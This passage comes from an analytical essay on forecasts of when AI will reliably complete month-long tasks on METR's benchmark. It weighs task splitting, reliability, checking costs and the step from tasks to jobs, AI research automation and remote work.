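The last column is a rough conversion that treats the scores as success rates and assumes METR's typical slope. A doubling time of 3.6 months would produce a gain of 0.8 doublings over about three months. Data science kept up with that rate, and database migration, where a program can probably check much of the result, went faster. Design barely improved, even though GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, so excellent results in a field where answers can be checked don't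 carry over to all other work.

These scores and the rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index make it doubtful that AI is improving much more slowly at real work as a whole than at METR's tasks. Slower improvement is more plausible in design, choosing research directions and other work where success is a matter of judgment.

The delay also depends on whether the forecast means a month of work for an experienced employee or for a newcomer. If the whole 33-fold gap applies, models would reach an experienced employee's month in mid-2029 at the recent rate. For a newcomer's month, the gap could be only two- to sevenfold, which would mean a delay of three to ten months and a date between April and November 2028.

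## Whether reliable month-long work would mean broad automation

If a public model in early 2028 completes 80% of month-long tasks like METR's, it could take over a lot of software work. A forecaster who concludes that it could also do most of what people do at a computer must assume that longer projects can be split into month-long parts, that 80% is reliable enough, and that an AI able to do the tasks in a job can do the job. Software projects can probably often be split this way. Whether 80% is enough depends mainly on how easily people can check the results. The assumption about jobs has the least support.

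### Splitting longer projects

Jobs last for years, so an AI that can only complete month-long tasks needs someone to divide the work. Todd expects this to need only a little human oversight, even for a doctoral thesis. Human managers could then hire hundreds of "digital workers" at once.

Cotra suggests that length might stop mattering at around a month because longer jobs can be divided into shorter ones. Several people can't easily share a one-hour job such as debugging a failing test, because each step depends on everything the programmer has just seen. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has distinct parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month-long job is easier to divide. A team building a shop's website can write a design document, give the checkout to one person and the inventory panel to another, and finish sooner than one person would. Teams nearly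 always divide projects that take years of work. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar argument in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. People sleep, take breaks and share work with colleagues, so they already divide their work into days, weeks, months and quarters, and have to isolate the context each piece needs and decide how to measure its success. Barak believes that even Andrew Wiles, who spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, broke the problem into intermediate results. Beyond some task length, an AI might therefore be able to simulate any combination of people working for any amount of time. Barak doesn't say that this task length is a month.

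In an online discussion, one forecaster argued that an AI with a reliable one-month horizon would be no more limited by task length than people are. When asked, the forecaster said this mostly meant a "true" horizon on real work rather than the one METR measures, though the claim was also plausible for well-scoped AI research done remotely. A model could therefore cross the threshold on METR's tasks without meeting the forecaster's condition.

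The obvious objection is that the argument seems to work for tasks of any length. Ho (2025), a researcher at Epoch AI, notes in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that one could naively argue that an AI able to do every one-second task could automate the whole economy, since larger tasks consist of smaller ones. Ho calls this absurd. The small tasks depend heavily on context, and it is hard to tell which one caused a wrong result. So splitting up work can only succeed if the pieces are above some minimum length. Cotra's examples suggest that for software this minimum is somewhere between a day and a month, but nobody has measured it.

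Cotra also doubts that splitting long projects into shorter tasks will fully work. Members of a good team understand the whole project in a way that their written task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people without this understanding could carry it out might take two months. An AI with a one-month horizon couldn't do that planning until its horizon doubled once more, which would delay the January 2028 date to about April at the recent rate. If planning always took a third of a project's length, an AI with a one-month horizon could run projects of at most three months, unless it could split the planning too.

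Some work can hardly be split into parts. Cotra's example is a mathematician who struggles with a conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. Handing work over also takes time, because whoever takes on the next part has to learn what happened in the earlier ones. METR's contractors were many times slower than the maintainers of its code, so six months of an experienced employee's work could take a series of newcomers far longer. AI agents have an advantage here because they can keep much more detailed records, which would be too expensive or tedious for a human team.

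If AIs can split projects into smaller tasks very well, broad automation would not require reliable month-long work. Cotra suggests that agents able to do 80-hour tasks consistently could make continuous progress on projects of any size. One AI would spend its week dividing up the work, and others would carry out the pieces. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's estimated eight hours, it would reach 80 hours in September 2027, four months before it reached a work-month.

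But "consistently" probably means more than 80% of the time. On METR's curve with the typical slope, a model that succeeds on 95% of 80-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of about 480 hours, or almost three months. By that standard, the date is mid-2028, later than the date for the one-month threshold. Splitting a project into parts makes each task shorter, but the model then has to complete each one more reliably.

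Splitting tasks also makes the threshold harder to define. METR requires that a task be hard to divide, and few month-long software tasks may meet that requirement. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A month-long project that a team could finish in three days would then be rated much easier than one that a team couldn't speed up.

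### When one part in five fails

Suppose a company splits a year-long project into twelve month-long parts, each dependent on the one before. If the AI has an 80% chance of completing each part and nobody checks the work, the whole project succeeds only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). If someone catches every failure and the AI can retry once, each part succeeds 96% of the time and the project 61%. With two retries, the figures are 99.2% and 91%, and the AI needs only about 15 attempts on average instead of twelve.

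These figures assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt and that nobody misses a failure. The table shows the project's chance of success when either assumption is wrong.

| Failures | No retries | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all caught | 7% | 61% | 91% |
| Random, four in five caught | 7% | 41% | 53% |
| Random, half caught | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| All caught, but half are on parts the AI can never do | 7% | 24% | 28% |
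| All caught, but all are on parts the AI can never do | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Permanent failures appear to be common, since repeated attempts at the same task in METR's runs mostly give the same result. If so, retries would help much less than the first row suggests. But the 7% may be too low. METR's curve, extended to a year-long task, gives a model with a one-month 80% horizon a 32% chance of success. This estimate is higher because the curve averages over easy and hard tasks. If the difficult parts cluster in certain projects, the AI will complete more of the other projects without help.

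A person can also take over the parts that the AI can't do. If the AI can never do 10% of the parts, a year-long project would still need an average of 1.2 months of human work, plus checking. The company would still save most of the labour, but it would have to keep someone who knows the project well enough to step in.

Broad automation would be much easier if the AI could recognise its own failures. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sketches a future in which AIs complete 90% of engineering tasks that take a few weeks. They still have gaps in their skills, but with some management they can do a junior research engineer's job, partly because they are good at noticing when they have failed or won't be able to finish. An 80% horizon doesn't measure this ability, so a model that reports all its failures can have the same horizon as one that reports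 none, even though the first is far more useful.

People fail at tasks too, so AI reliability should be compared with human reliability rather than with perfection. Ho notes that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of one-hour tasks. But many of them had little reason to persist, so their failure rate is weak evidence of how often a suitable employee would fail at a month-long assignment.

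### When delegating saves money

Whether 80% is good enough depends on what failures cost. Suppose a company has a person check the AI's work and redo it whenever the check finds a failure. Using the AI is cheaper than giving the whole task to a person if

A + C + (1 − p)(dH + (1 − d)L) < H

where A is the price of the AI's attempt, C is the cost of checking, p is the AI's success rate, and d is the share of failures that the check catches. H is what a person charges to do the task, and L is the loss from a failure that nobody notices.

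At the earlier rate of $100 an hour, a work-month costs $16,700 and an AI attempt about $500. Suppose two days of checking, at $1,600, catch four failures in five. With 80% reliability, a person has to redo 16% of the tasks, which adds an average of $2,700 per task. The total is $4,800 per task, before any losses from the 4% of tasks with unnoticed failures. The AI is cheaper as long as an unnoticed failure costs less than about $300,000.

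An unnoticed failure in an internal tool that summarises sales figures might cost $10,000, which makes the average total $5,200, less than a third of the price of a person. An unnoticed failure in software that calculates customers' bills might cost $2 million, which raises the average total to $85,000, five times the price of a person. Even if a person would let the same error through once in a hundred times, which adds $20,000 to the human cost, the person is still much cheaper.

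The company could solve the billing problem with a more reliable AI or with better checking. With the same two-day check, the AI would need a success rate of about 92%. If two weeks of checking caught 98% of failures, the average total cost at 80% reliability would be about $20,000, compared with $36,700 for a person.

If checking is free and catches every failure, the condition becomes p > A/H, so even a 4% success rate would save money. Some software work comes close to this, because automatic tests can catch almost every important failure. So 80% isn't a natural threshold, since it is much too strict for some work and much too lenient for other work.

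In the METR note of January 2026, Kwa writes that tasks where failures are serious and results are hard to verify may be worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. If METR's curve is right at such high success rates, a model with an 80% horizon of one month would reach 98% only on tasks of about nine hours. Reaching 98% on month-long tasks would take 4.2 more doublings of the horizon, or 15 months at the recent rate.

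Cheaper AI would not change much. Barak writes that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling at least tenfold a year. In the example above, a decline at that rate would soon remove most of the $500 for the AI's attempt, but not the $4,300 for checking and redoing work.

Checking the work of coding agents is already a problem for companies that use them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study in which agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review offset the gains. A longer horizon could make the problem worse. Kwa warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take people longer to fix.

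### From tasks to jobs

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, and they still apply at one month. The hours measure how long a newcomer would take, the tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

A newcomer's lack of context might matter less over a month, because a new employee takes about that long to learn the job. But METR's tasks come with the information needed to do them, so success on them is little evidence that an AI could find out for itself which colleague to ask or what a customer really wants.

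Email shows that short tasks can also be hard to automate. In 2025, when the best models had 50% horizons of about an hour, Ho asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less time. Ho reviewed several recent messages, including one about a possible job, a follow-up to an earlier conversation and a request for feedback on some work. In each case, an AI would have lacked either information or knowledge of Ho's preferences. Giving it everything it needed might mean regularly recording in-person conversations, which raises privacy and security problems.

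Since then, the estimated 80% horizon has reached about eight hours on METR's tasks, but the best models still do not meet Epoch AI's standard on its employees' regular work. Task length is therefore not the main obstacle for much of this work. A one-month horizon would help only if the training that produced it also made models better at gathering context and judging what people want. That could well happen to some extent, because misunderstandings can derail a long project at many points.

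Todd acknowledged most of this in the essay that made the case for multi-week tasks. Getting a shelf installed is a simple job, but it involves choosing a design that suits the room, hiring a contractor, agreeing a price and checking the result. AI in early 2025 was very bad at all of these. He expected AI to improve at work like this later than at well-defined tasks, and described a possible period in which AI does month-long tasks but human leaders remain a crucial bottleneck.

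### Software tasks and AI research

"Broad automation" could mean that AI does many month-long software tasks, that it fully automates AI research, that it can do most remote work, or that companies replace their workers with it. Reaching the one-month threshold would be strong evidence only for the first. A model that reached it could do most self-contained software projects of that length, if someone specified them well and the failures were easy to find.

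Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own research soon generally don't think a one-month horizon would be enough. In the 2025 online discussion of METR's trend, one of them gave median dates of the end of 2028 for automating AI research and the end of 2029 for AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of current intellectual labour. A commenter took this to mean that month-long software tasks at 80% reliability would be enough to automate AI research, and found that surprisingly fast.

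The forecaster replied that even a one-year horizon at 50% reliability would very likely not be enough. The 2028 date relied on AI speeding up research before fully automating it, and on the chance of further breakthroughs. The forecaster's best guess for the end of 2028 was an 80% horizon of about three years, 36 times the one-month threshold. The early date therefore does not support the threshold, because under this forecast models would pass it well before they automated research.

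The AI Futures Project has also used a much higher requirement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says an AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had assumed that this would take an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered the figure to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The table shows when models would reach each horizon on METR's tasks if horizons kept growing at a constant rate from GPT-6 Astra's eight hours.

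| 80% horizon | Why it matters | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | Cotra's level for projects of any size, if splitting works and 80% is enough | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| One month | The threshold | January 2028 | April 2029 |
| One year | Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder | early 2029 | mid-2031 |
| Three years | The 2025 forecaster's guess for the end of 2028 | mid-2029 | spring 2032 |

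Requiring one year instead of one month therefore delays the forecast date by about a year at the recent rate and by two years at the slower one. Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one in response to a single new model, which shows how little evidence there is for any particular figure.

By August, the group had less confidence in the whole approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", or how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. This measure includes the time engineers spend checking and correcting the AI's work, which a time horizon leaves out. Kwa points out that converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require data on how long people spend writing prompts,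 waiting for results and reviewing them.

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast came after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. The forecast puts full automation of research before the January 2028 date for month-long tasks. If they are right, either horizons will soon grow much faster than they have so far, or AI will automate research before it can do 80% of month-long tasks on a suite like METR's. In the second case, the threshold would be too high for AI research, whereas most of the objections above suggest it is too low.

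Redwood Research's sketch illustrates what could remain to be done after the threshold. Written in late 2025, it describes what would have to happen for Anthropic to be right that extremely powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, which the author thought only about 6% likely. In the sketch, by September 2026 AIs complete most engineering tasks that take many months, and human research engineers work about five times as fast as they would without AI. Yet the AIs still fail many tasks that the best engineers can do in a week. Full automation of research engineering takes another three months, and full automation of AI research another two after that.

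The sketch's dates were wrong, since the 80% horizons Naam reports for AI companies' internal tasks are still far below a few weeks. But its order of events is plausible, with engineers first handing over most of their coding while people still fill the gaps and choose what to work on. Todd guessed that giving every AI researcher ten digital engineers, each able to complete multi-week projects, could more than double the field's productivity. Reaching the threshold would be good evidence for such a large speed-up, but not for research without people.

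### Remote work

Barak offers a simple model in which AI would automate most work quickly as its horizon grows. It assumes that the share of tasks that take a person at least time T is proportional to 1/T, and that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI can't do. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI would go from doing half of an industry's tasks to doing 97% of them in two years.

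By the same reasoning, the rise from eight hours to one month would leave only a twenty-first of the tasks that AI can't do today. If AI could already do half of an industry's tasks, it would be able to do almost 98% of them at the threshold. Barak calls the model very rough and not really justified. It assumes that length is the only thing that stops AI from doing a task. If half of the tasks that AI can't do today instead depended on context that a longer horizon didn't supply, AI would be able to do about 74% of the industry's tasks.

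Outside software, AI faces obstacles other than task length. If the time horizon for software reached one month and the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and screen-based computer work remained, the horizon for screen-based work would be only about two to four hours. Ho cites an estimate that remote work makes up about 35% of tasks in the US economy, and software is a much smaller share. A result from METR's suite therefore can't establish that AI can do most remote work. Showing that would require similar success rates in other fields, on tasks where the AI has to find the context and people judge the result.

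The tasks that AI can't do also limit the gain from those it can. In a model that Barak takes from the economist B. Jones, a worker's output rises by a factor of

1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

where ρ is the share of the work that AI can't do and λ is how many times more productive AI is than people at the rest. If AI does 80% of a job ten times as productively, output rises 3.6-fold. Even with infinitely productive AI, it can't rise more than fivefold, because the person still has to do the other 20%.

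On similar reasoning, Barak estimates that fully automating the software industry would raise US GDP by only about 2%. Automating all cognitive labour, which he puts at 30% of GDP or more, would raise it by about 42%. These figures leave out any effect of AI on the productivity of other industries, for example through new inventions.

### Replacing workers

An AI that can do a job doesn't necessarily replace the person who has it. According to Barak, the share of tasks that machines perform has grown steadily over the past 80 years, by single-digit percentages a year. AI that halved the share of tasks still done by people every six months would break completely with that trend.

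Computing power could also run short. Redwood Research doubts that even the far more capable AI that Anthropic predicted would have enough to automate all remote white-collar jobs at once, though it might have enough for more than a quarter of those in the United States. Companies would presumably start with the jobs where AI saved the most money.

Firms would also have to reorganise their work. Ho argues that past automation often required this because tasks depend so much on context. A firm that wanted AI to handle a customer's complaint from start to finish might have to write down rules that employees now know from experience, give the AI access to several databases, and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

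Resistance can delay adoption even where AI performs well. In the 2025 discussion of METR's trend, one commenter thought that GPT-5 was probably already better than most general practitioners at most tasks, but that heavy resistance could hold back AI diagnosis.

Some people don't use AI because it doesn't help them. Ho cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents said they never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools weren't helpful, required or used for their work, while only 14% said they didn't understand how to use them and 12% said they didn't trust them. More capable models could lead some of the 58% to start using AI, even if attitudes didn't change. Barak expects that adoption might be uneven for this reason, changing little for a while and then rising suddenly as companies learn to use abilities the models already had.
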